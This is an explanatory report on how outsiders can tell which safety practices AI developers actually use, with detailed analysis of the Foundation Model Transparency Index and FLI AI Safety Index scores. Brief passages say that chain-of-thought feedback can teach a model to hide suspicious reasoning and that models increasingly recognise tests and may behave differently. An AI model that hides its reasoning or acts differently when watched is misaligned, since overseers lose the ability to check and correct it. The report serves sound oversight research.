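# How outsiders measure which published safety practices AI developers actually use

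## What the gap is and what an outsider can observe

General-purpose AI models can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and code to producing images. Developers, the organisations that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. Developers, universities and government institutes have published many techniques for making the models safer, and a developer can often adopt techniques that others have described. Finding out which developers do so, and on which models, is much harder.

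The gap is between the safety practices that are available and those that developers deploy. An available practice is a technique or procedure described publicly in enough detail for another developer to adopt it. A deployed practice is one that a developer applies to a given model or product. Papers and code show which practices are available, but deployment depends on decisions inside the company, and much of the record of those decisions stays there. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but much of this never reaches outsiders. Developers withhold some information about training data for ordinary reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, staying competitive and securing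 the model. Secrecy can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed data, so outsiders can infer little from secrecy alone.

### Eight practices and the traces they leave

Some safety practices are safeguards, meaning measures that stop a model or product from giving harmful help, and users may encounter them. Others are procedures that don't affect anything a customer sees.

| Practice | What the developer does | Trace in the product |
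|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Embeds a hidden signal in generated text, images, video or audio that marks the content as machine-made | Strong, for anyone who has a working detector |
| Input and output filters | Runs separate checks that screen requests and answers and block harmful ones | Partial: the block is visible, its cause often is not |
| Refusal training | Trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, including ones that an attacker has disguised | Partial, for the same reason |
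| Filtering of training data | Removes harmful material before training, so that the model does not learn from it | Faint: a gap in what the model knows |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measures whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack | None |
| Protection of model weights | Guards the numerical parameters of the trained model against theft | None, unless the protection fails |
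| Monitoring of internal use | Watches what staff and AI agents do with models inside the company, including unreleased ones | None |
| Keeping the chain of thought out of the training reward | Neither rewards nor penalises the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer | None that an outsider can read with confidence |

Watermarks are designed to be detected, but outsiders can observe refusal training and filters only through their combined result. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 edition that developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models together with filters on inputs and outputs, so a user who gets a refusal seldom knows which layer produced it.

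Filtering training data should leave a model without knowledge of the filtered topics, and a tester could check whether that knowledge is missing. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively once testers put a textbook or scientific paper into its prompt. A product with web search could supply missing knowledge in the same way. A small model may also lack the knowledge simply because it is small.

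The last practice in the table concerns a model's chain of thought, which developers can read for signs of misleading or harmful reasoning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* that feedback based on this text may teach a model to hide suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output. Users could therefore see an innocent-looking chain of thought whether or not the developer had made this mistake.

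### Published, workable, promised, in use, effective

People often conflate at least five different states when they say that a safety technique "exists" or that the industry "has" it. Evidence for one state is often weak evidence for the others. Training data filtering illustrates most of these states.

The technique is *published*, since several groups that build open datasets have released their filtering pipelines. It is *workable at scale* only if a developer has the resources to use it on a full-size model and can do so without spoiling the result. Casper and colleagues cite a multi-stage filter from 2025 that needed less than 1% of the computing power later used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Nobody yet knows whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training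 run.

A developer has *promised* a practice when it has publicly committed to it, usually in a safety framework, the written policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of these promises are conditional. A typical one commits the developer to tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer whose models have not reached that point can fully keep its promise without having any of these safeguards in place.

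Saying that a practice is in use means little without saying where. It may cover the flagship model but not the cheaper one, the chat application but not the interface that other companies build on, or only a sample of traffic. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are an extreme case. A developer can release filters alongside such a model, but anyone who runs it on their own machine can easily switch them off, so the same model can have filters in the developer's application and none on someone else's server. A claim about data filtering needs to specify how much material the developer removed and from which model's training set. According to Casper and colleagues, system cards (also called model cards), the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, often omit the amount of data filtered and the computing power used to filter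 it.

Finally, a practice is *effective* if it reduces the harm it targets. Results for data filtering conflict. Some studies found that it significantly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological risk. Another found one implementation ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on whole scientific domains than on simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and that success may depend on details of implementation. System cards tend to leave out those details, so it is hard to tell why one developer's filter worked and another's did not.

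Practices do not always pass through these states in order. A developer may use a practice it has neither published nor promised, or promise one that nobody has shown to work on a large model.

### Three sources of evidence

Outsiders have three places to look. The largest by volume is disclosure, which covers anything a developer states publicly about its own practice, including system cards, safety frameworks, transparency reports and blog posts. Disclosure can cover practices that leave no trace in the product, but it is written by the party with the most to gain from a good impression. Projects such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) use public evidence to score developers on a set of criteria, called indicators. A developer's score can be compared with the peer ceiling, which is the score of a hypothetical developer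 that matches the best-scoring peer on every indicator. The difference shows how much better the developer could do by copying what its rivals already do.

The second source is the product's behaviour. With most commercial models, outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. Open-weight models also allow white-box access, which lets researchers inspect the weights and internal computations. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or product misbehave. They commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test requests that obtain the forbidden behaviour. Behaviour is harder for a developer to embellish than prose, but it mainly shows whether safeguards work and only indirectly what they are. A red team may also find nothing because it lacked time or access. A newer difficulty is evaluation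 awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.

Prompting a model won't reveal its developer's security arrangements, training decisions or internal monitoring. Only people with inside access can see these: employees, outside evaluators whom the developer lets in, government testers, and investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong. There are few such people, and many can see only what the developer allows. Because so much of AI development is hidden from the public, some governance frameworks now include protection for whistleblowers.

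### How much an observation should count

All three sources yield observations that fit more than one story. The likelihood ratio is a way to measure how far an observation favours one story over the other. It divides the probability of the observation if the developer uses the practice by the probability of the same observation if the developer does not. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

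odds after = odds before × P(observation, if in use) ÷ P(observation, if not in use)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. The further it lies from 1, in either direction, the more the observation tells.

Two invented cases show the range. Both start from even odds, a 50% probability that the developer uses the practice.

Suppose a watermark detector fires 95% of the time when a mark is present and 1% of the time when it is absent. If the detector fires, the ratio is 95, so the odds that the developer uses the watermark move from 1:1 to 95:1, and the probability rises from 50% to about 99%. If it doesn't fire, the ratio is 5% divided by 99%, and the probability falls from 50% to about 5%.

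Now suppose a tester asks a model for dangerous biological detail and the model refuses. Say that models refuse 90% of the time when the developer filtered the training data, and 70% of the time when it did not, since refusal training and output filters also produce refusals. The ratio of these two rates is only about 1.3, so a refusal raises the probability that the developer filtered its data from 50% to about 56%. If 100 out of 200 developers filter their data, the tester would see refusals from 90 that filter and 70 that do not, and 90 out of 160 is about 56%.

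The refusal is weaker evidence than it would seem from the 90% alone, because the 70% matters too. Asking again helps less than one might hope. Nineteen independent refusals would outweigh a single signal from the detector, but these refusals are not independent, because a model trained to refuse will refuse most of the nineteen prompts whether or not its developer filtered anything.

The probability that a developer uses a practice also depends on how common the practice is. If only one developer in ten uses it, that probability is about 91% after the same detector signal and 12.5% after the same refusal.

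The harder number to estimate is usually how often the evidence would appear if a developer did not use the practice. For a watermark, a tester can estimate this by running the detector on unmarked material. For data filtering, the tester would need comparable models trained without the filter, which are rarely available. Similarly, a claim in a system card is strong evidence only if a developer that had not used the practice would be unlikely to make it.

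### What is known about uptake

The broadest public reviews of the subject are the editions and updates of the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the key update of November 2025, Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers often apply safeguards inconsistently and that there are few shared metrics for how safeguards perform in the real world. They count at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year, but this counts what companies have promised, whether or not they have done it. They also cite a study of how well companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. It found that their record was uneven, best on marking the origin of content, for example by watermarking, and worst on securing model weights.

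There are two possible explanations for that ranking. Developers may keep the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the others. Or, if the study relied on public evidence, the ranking may reflect differences in what companies disclose, since a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. The ranking alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, weight security is hard to judge from outside.

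In a few cases, a promise visibly led developers to use a safety practice. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported stronger security, deployment controls and monitoring for new models, after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. The evidence is the companies' own account. The update addresses the reliability of such accounts by citing an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 20 organisations in a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

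The 2026 edition, published in February, distinguishes more clearly between practices. Bengio and colleagues write that adversarial training, in which a developer attacks its own model and trains it to resist, is "almost ubiquitously used" on the most advanced models, while interpretability tools and formal verification have seen little use in production systems. It is not publicly known how widely developers train today's most advanced models with techniques that help humans judge a model's answers to complex tasks. The claim about adversarial training is plausible, but it looks more like expert judgement than a count, because its two references are the ones the edition gives elsewhere for the training techniques themselves.

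The 2026 edition reports that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks are still limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audit exists. Laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosure about risks, but the edition says it is too early to assess in detail what these laws have changed.

Developers have published even less about dangerous-capability tests on open-weight models. A realistic test has to include tampering, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to drop its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile retraining before release. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, so the count of one is only a lower limit.

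The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the problem in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, AISI wrote that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. It also wrote that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, in which case tests of public products would miss those models. AISI planned to present draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, the transparency of automated research and risk management.

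## Scoring public disclosures: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish about their most important foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in October 2023. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. About two thirds of the fall from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The team announced the results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). This is the index's third edition, and *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, still treated it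 as the latest on 13 October 2026.

### How a company earns a point

The 2025 edition divides its indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover training data, labour, computing power and cost. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, what the company allows, how it monitors use and who oversees its decisions.

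Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the fourth indicator covers whether the company names the five largest sources of training data from its own products. OpenAI's entry is "Not disclosed" and scores 0. A short answer would have been enough, since the imaginary company in the sample answer names only its chatbot and its social media platform.

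For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on their own flagship model and had four weeks to answer 100 questions. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, using company websites, model cards, code repositories and regulatory filings. It did not score the other ten. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

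Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people assigning points at random, at roughly the same overall rate, would agree 50% to 60% of the time, so the criteria seem to leave fairly little room for personal judgment. The agreement rate measures only whether two readers judged a text alike, not whether the text was true.

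Finally, the companies received their scores and had a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average score.

The Stanford centres that host the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM ranked first in 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scoring. The team publishes the scored reports, so readers can check each point against the text it was based on.

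### Scores in 2025

The table lists the 13 companies by total score. The last column shows how many points each company earned on the five indicators about risks and the five about mitigations, the index's word for safeguards. These counts follow from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for each group of indicators.

| Company and model | Who wrote the report | Total, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 |
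|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Index team | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | 2 |
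| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | −37 | 1 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Index team | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |

A company's total score is a poor guide to what it publishes about safety. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, has twice OpenAI's total but earned only four of the ten points on risks and mitigations, while OpenAI earned seven. Writer earned many of its points elsewhere, including all nine for computing power, where OpenAI earned none. The upstream indicators also account for much of the gap between the highest and lowest totals, since IBM satisfied all 34 of them and Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none.

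Fewer companies disclose how well their safeguards work than disclose which safeguards they use. Eight of the 13 companies list the mitigations they added after the model's main training, such as refusal training. Five of these (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) also state which risk each mitigation is meant to address. Without that information, an outside tester can hardly judge whether a mitigation works. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of how well their mitigations work, and no company releases the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.

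Similarly, nine companies list the risks they considered during development, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM made its risk tests reproducible. Five companies name the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. Seven publish risk thresholds, the levels at which a company would add safety checks or hold a model back.

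Twelve of the 13 companies, all except Midjourney, publish results from tests of what their models can do. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation, which is that good capability results help sell a product, whereas published risk results may help someone sue. The capability results are also hard to check, because only two companies let outsiders reproduce them and none reports how much its training data overlaps with the test questions. Such overlap can inflate a score.

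Companies disclose more where customers or lawyers need a document. Every company publishes terms of use and states which uses it permits and prohibits. The average score is 69% on acceptable use policies but 43% on monitoring after release. The monitoring indicators include rewards for people who find flaws, legal protection for outside researchers and the reporting of misuse.

IBM earned nine of the ten points on risks and mitigations, and no company earned the tenth, so nine is also the peer ceiling. The median company has three, so most could publish far more by copying a competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts the peer ceiling for written safety frameworks much lower, at 54%. IBM may have less to lose from openness than its larger rivals, though. It estimated the full cost of one Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and a company that spends far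 more may be more reluctant to reveal its methods.

### What a point proves, and what a zero proves

A point shows that a company made a statement specific enough to meet the criterion. For a safeguard, the statement is usually that the company uses it. A large company that makes a precise false statement risks legal and reputational harm, so a detailed description deserves some trust. A general remark about "safety training" carries little of that risk because it fits almost any practice.

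Even the point for testing mitigations rests on the company's own test of its safeguard. The point shows that the company published a result, but without a reproducible version of the test, an outsider can't tell how hard it was.

Some disclosures don't describe a practice. Much of the new information in 2024 concerned human labour in the creation of training data, and several companies disclosed that they used none. Since 2025 a company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it. This rule probably explains why the company Writer has full marks for usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its model. Writer disclosed that it lacks key information of this kind, because its customers run the model in their own products.

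The published percentages imply that IBM and AI21 Labs both satisfied the indicator on preventing the theft of model weights, yet the models assessed are open-weight. The companies' security measures may well matter before release or for other models, but they can't protect weights that are already public.

A zero is even more ambiguous. The company may not have the practice, may have it without disclosing it, or may have described it too vaguely or too late. For example, the indicator on risk evaluations requires publication at the time of release, so thorough tests published two months later score zero.

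Companies sometimes explain why they withhold information. Anthropic responds to 27 indicators by saying that the information is proprietary. Amazon acknowledges that it does not disclose the answer for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledges the same for 30. Google gives different reasons for different indicators, arguing that details about training data could help attackers poison that data and that figures for computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. These replies don't help outsiders infer the undisclosed answers.

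Each score also covers a single model. OpenAI's 35 points, for example, are based on what it published about o3, its flagship as of May 2025.

### Did transparency decline?

Press coverage mostly accepted the fall without questioning it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), following Stanford's annual AI Index, reported it as a decline in the overall level of disclosure. Exame was more careful and noted that the criteria had changed.

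The criteria were only one of the changes. The team scored 14 companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine appear in both editions. The published scores allow a rough breakdown of the fall, in three steps:

- The 14 companies of 2024 averaged 58. Without the five that the team did not score again, the average for that year is about 55.
- The nine companies scored in both years went from about 55 to about 49.
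- The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the 2025 average down to about 41.

A comparison of like with like therefore shows a fall of five or six points, where the headline figure is 17.

The changes behind this smaller average vary widely. Seven of the nine companies lost points, four of them fewer than ten. Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Mistral's case is unusual because its flagship changed from the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3. Mistral also stopped writing its own report.

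Seven of the nine companies wrote their own reports in both years, and they lost fewer than two points on average. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but left the team to write them in 2025, and they lost 21 points on average. Two companies are too few to show that the missing reports caused the drop, especially as Anthropic lost only five points and still discussed its scores at length with the team. But there is little sign that the companies that kept taking part have generally become less transparent.

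The team also changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 in 2025, 55 were new, 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and only nine were the same as before. The team made many of the requirements stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A claim that outsiders can reproduce a test now requires published code and prompts.

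Other changes made points easier to get. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources, and they can earn credit for explaining that a supplier holds the missing information. Nobody has measured the net effect of these revisions, so a fall of five or six points could come from harder questions alone.

Better evidence of a decline comes from cases in which a company stopped answering a question that it had answered before. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

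- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, along with figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. It gave none of these in 2025.
- Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained on 16,000 chips of a given type. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the hours of use, but not the number of chips.

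One lost disclosure directly concerns safety. In 2024 OpenAI's disclosures included a passage from the GPT-4 system card on how the company caught misuse, using human reviewers, automated classifiers, and penalties ranging from warnings to bans. The o3 system card covered the subject in much less detail. This doesn't necessarily mean enforcement weakened, because OpenAI may have kept using the same reviewers and classifiers throughout.

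These examples show that some companies became more secretive about particular facts, but they do not measure the whole industry, because the team picked them as illustrations. However, the six companies that appear in all three editions scored about seven points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta had been the most open of the six in 2023, followed by OpenAI, but by 2025 they were in the last two places.

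Participation fell by more than any of these scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 submitted a report (14 reports), compared with 30% in 2025 (seven reports). The rewritten indicators can't have caused this drop by making answers harder to score, but the longer list of questions about internal matters may have deterred some companies. The team also contacted a somewhat different and larger group in 2025.

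### What happens when somebody asks

The rise in scores in 2024 needs to be interpreted as carefully as the fall in 2025. For the first edition, the team searched for information that ten companies had already made public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes a follow-up six months later that applied the same 100 indicators to 14 companies. This time the team asked each company to submit a report, which could include information the company had not previously made public.

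The average rose by 21 points. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that was also in the first edition disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of their points. The new information mainly concerned human labour, the computing power used in training, and how companies enforce their usage policies.

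It is unlikely that so many companies changed their practices on so many matters within half a year. Mostly they wrote down what they were already doing, or not doing. The two rounds are not fully comparable, because the second covered more companies, all of which had agreed to take part. But both rounds used the same indicators, so easier questions can't explain the rise in scores.

In the 2025 edition, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that left the writing to the index team averaged 25. IBM and Writer raised the first group's average a good deal, but the other five companies in it still averaged 42.

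Companies that refuse to write a report may be more secretive in general, which would explain part of this gap. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a report can't improve much because they depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others scored 3.5. The reporting companies were more open by about 30%, but on the full index they scored more than twice as high.

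The rest of the gap probably comes from facts that only the company could supply. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. Outsiders can read a usage policy themselves, but they can't find out how a company divides its computing power among its teams unless the company tells them.

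To check whether it had overlooked public information, the team also gave the same search to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each of the six companies, the agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators that the human searchers had missed, while the humans had found information on eight that the agent missed. Most of the agent's finds concerned downstream matters, where relevant facts are scattered over many pages. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything. The team combined both sets of findings before it scored the companies, and no AI system decided a score. An ordinary reader who finds nothing about a company's safety practices has usually searched far less thoroughly than the team or the agent.

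Asking even had some effect on the security of model weights, where eight of the 13 companies now describe their protections.

An invented example shows how much this matters for interpreting a score of zero. Suppose that 60% of the companies that use a safeguard describe it publicly, and 5% of those that don't use it claim to. If we start with a 50% probability that a company uses the safeguard, a public description raises that probability to about 92%, and silence lowers it to about 30%. If nobody has asked, and only 20% of the companies that use the safeguard describe it, silence lowers the probability only to about 46%.

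An outsider who wants to know about a practice should therefore find out whether anyone has asked the company directly. A company's silence after a direct question is more informative than a missing web page, although it may still reflect a lawyer's advice.

### Does the index distort transparency?

In 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and releases open language models, and others objected that the index distorts transparency. The way the index awards points partly supports this objection.

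Each indicator is worth one point. A company gets the same credit for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing tests of whether its safeguards work or releasing its model's weights, although the weights let researchers run experiments that no document can replace. In 2025, Writer scored 72 with a closed model and DeepSeek scored 32 with an open-weight one, even though DeepSeek's is more useful to someone who wants to examine the model.

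The index also favours companies with the staff and the motive to fill in a long form. IBM wrote almost all of its answers in the format of the team's sample answers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, more than twice the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers often want assurances about training data and risks before they buy, so these companies may have had much of the paperwork ready. The index covers only companies, so it leaves out non-profit and academic developers, including some of the groups most likely to release their data and code along with the model.

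A reasonable counterargument is that the index measures information, and open weights leave much of it out. Nobody can tell from DeepSeek's weights which data the company removed before training or which outside experts tested the model for risks. DeepSeek could have published both and kept its weights open. The index also doesn't disadvantage open developers overall. The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points in 2025, against 35 for the eight with closed ones. But this lead depends on IBM and AI21 Labs, as the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30.

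Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were of no use to anyone. The stricter 2025 indicators are meant to correct this, but they also make it harder to compare one year with the next, and that comparison is the main reason for having an annual index.

These objections apply less to the individual indicators than to the total score. A reader can ignore the organisation charts and energy figures, look up which three companies published tests of their safeguards, and read what those companies wrote.

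## Grading by an expert panel: the FLI AI Safety Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether a company has published a fact, not whether the fact reflects well on the company. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, has experts judge how good each company's safety practices are. FLI publishes the results as letter grades, like those in American schools.

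The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers nine companies. FLI graded six companies in the first edition, in November 2024, and published two more editions in July and December 2025. FLI describes the index as biannual, so a Winter 2026 edition may follow soon, but the page for the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), still lists the July 2026 edition as the latest.

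### From evidence to grade

FLI chose the companies mainly by their standing in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the one new company in this edition. FLI kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though it no longer had a model in the top ten.

FLI's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They kept all 35 from the previous edition and added one on serious incidents and one on military use. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes from system cards, research papers, company policies, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey that FLI emailed to the companies in April.

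Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered. The previous edition also had five participants, according to FLI's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

The staff put the evidence into grading sheets, with the companies side by side on each indicator and a summary of the relevant laws. The sheets also cover how regulation works in China, where companies make fewer voluntary commitments but may follow draft rules before they take effect.

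Seven reviewers received the sheets. Five are AI researchers: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. The other two are Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford and is new to the panel.

Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise. The sheets describe what each letter means, but reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. FLI publishes these averages and a selection of comments but keeps the individual grades confidential.

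### Results and changes since winter

The table compares the overall scores with those of the previous edition. The last column shows the grades for Risk Assessment, the domain that covers how companies test their models for danger. The winter grades for that domain come from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Risk Assessment, winter to summer |
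|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | B to C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | B to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | C+ to C+ |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 | D+ to F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | D to F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | D to D- |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | D to F |
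| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | n/a | F in summer |

The overall letter grades all fit a rule of rounding down, under which a company gets a C+ only if its score reaches 2.3. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C, though FLI still calls the 2.28 a C+ in one place.

One of FLI's key findings is that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated this finding, but it depends on FLI's rounding rule. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter grade instead, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Anthropic would rise to B-, and OpenAI would keep its C+.

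Of the eight companies that appear in both editions, six got a lower grade in Risk Assessment and only Meta got a higher one. Four of the eight got a lower overall letter grade. The reviewers had some reason to be stricter, since no company ran a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task) for the model FLI assessed. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but ran none for Opus 4.7. FLI found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since GPT-5.

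However, a lower grade doesn't prove that a company now does less testing. The reviewers may expect more as models become more capable, and the panel has changed. xAI also stopped answering the survey between the two editions. Its grades fell from C to D for Information Sharing and from D to F for Governance and Accountability, but some of that decline may reflect missing survey answers rather than a change in its practices.

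### What the average hides

Anthropic's overall score shows how much detail disappears. Its letters were C+ for Risk Assessment, B- for Current Harms, B- for Safety Frameworks, D+ for Existential Safety, B for Governance and Accountability, and B+ for Information Sharing. In numbers:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. It differs by 0.11 because FLI averages the unrounded domain scores, which are slightly higher than the numerical values of the letter grades.

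Anthropic's average of 2.66 doesn't show how uneven its grades are. Its best and worst domains are two full grades apart. The average also barely changed after the winter edition, although four of its six domain grades rose and the other two fell.

Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop development if their models came close to a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Only five of the nine companies have published a framework of their own, and the reviewers found Anthropic's the most detailed, so the detail may have outweighed the weaker promise. Readers can't tell from the grade alone that a company promised less and explained it better.

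A company can also rank higher overall than one that does better on a particular practice. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank above xAI, but xAI did better in Risk Assessment. It published results from tests of its model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and of its tendency to deceive. FLI found no comparable safety evaluations from the other two. They rank higher because of Current Harms, where both have a C-. xAI received an F there after reports that its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. That difference is worth about 0.28 points overall, more than the gap between xAI and either company.

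The companies' grades barely differ in Existential Safety, which covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies have an F, and the best grade in FLI's table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. FLI writes that no company exceeds a C- in this domain, which is technically true but suggests that at least one company reached a C-.

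### What the 37 indicators measure

The indicators cover three different kinds of thing. Some could fit under more than one heading, but a reasonable count looks like this:

| What the indicator concerns | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, including written ones | 23 | Dangerous-capability tests, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws, internal monitoring, safety frameworks, whistleblowing policy |
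| Positions and participation | 8 | Signing the EU code of practice, endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement, answering FLI's survey, lobbying on AI laws, working with the military |
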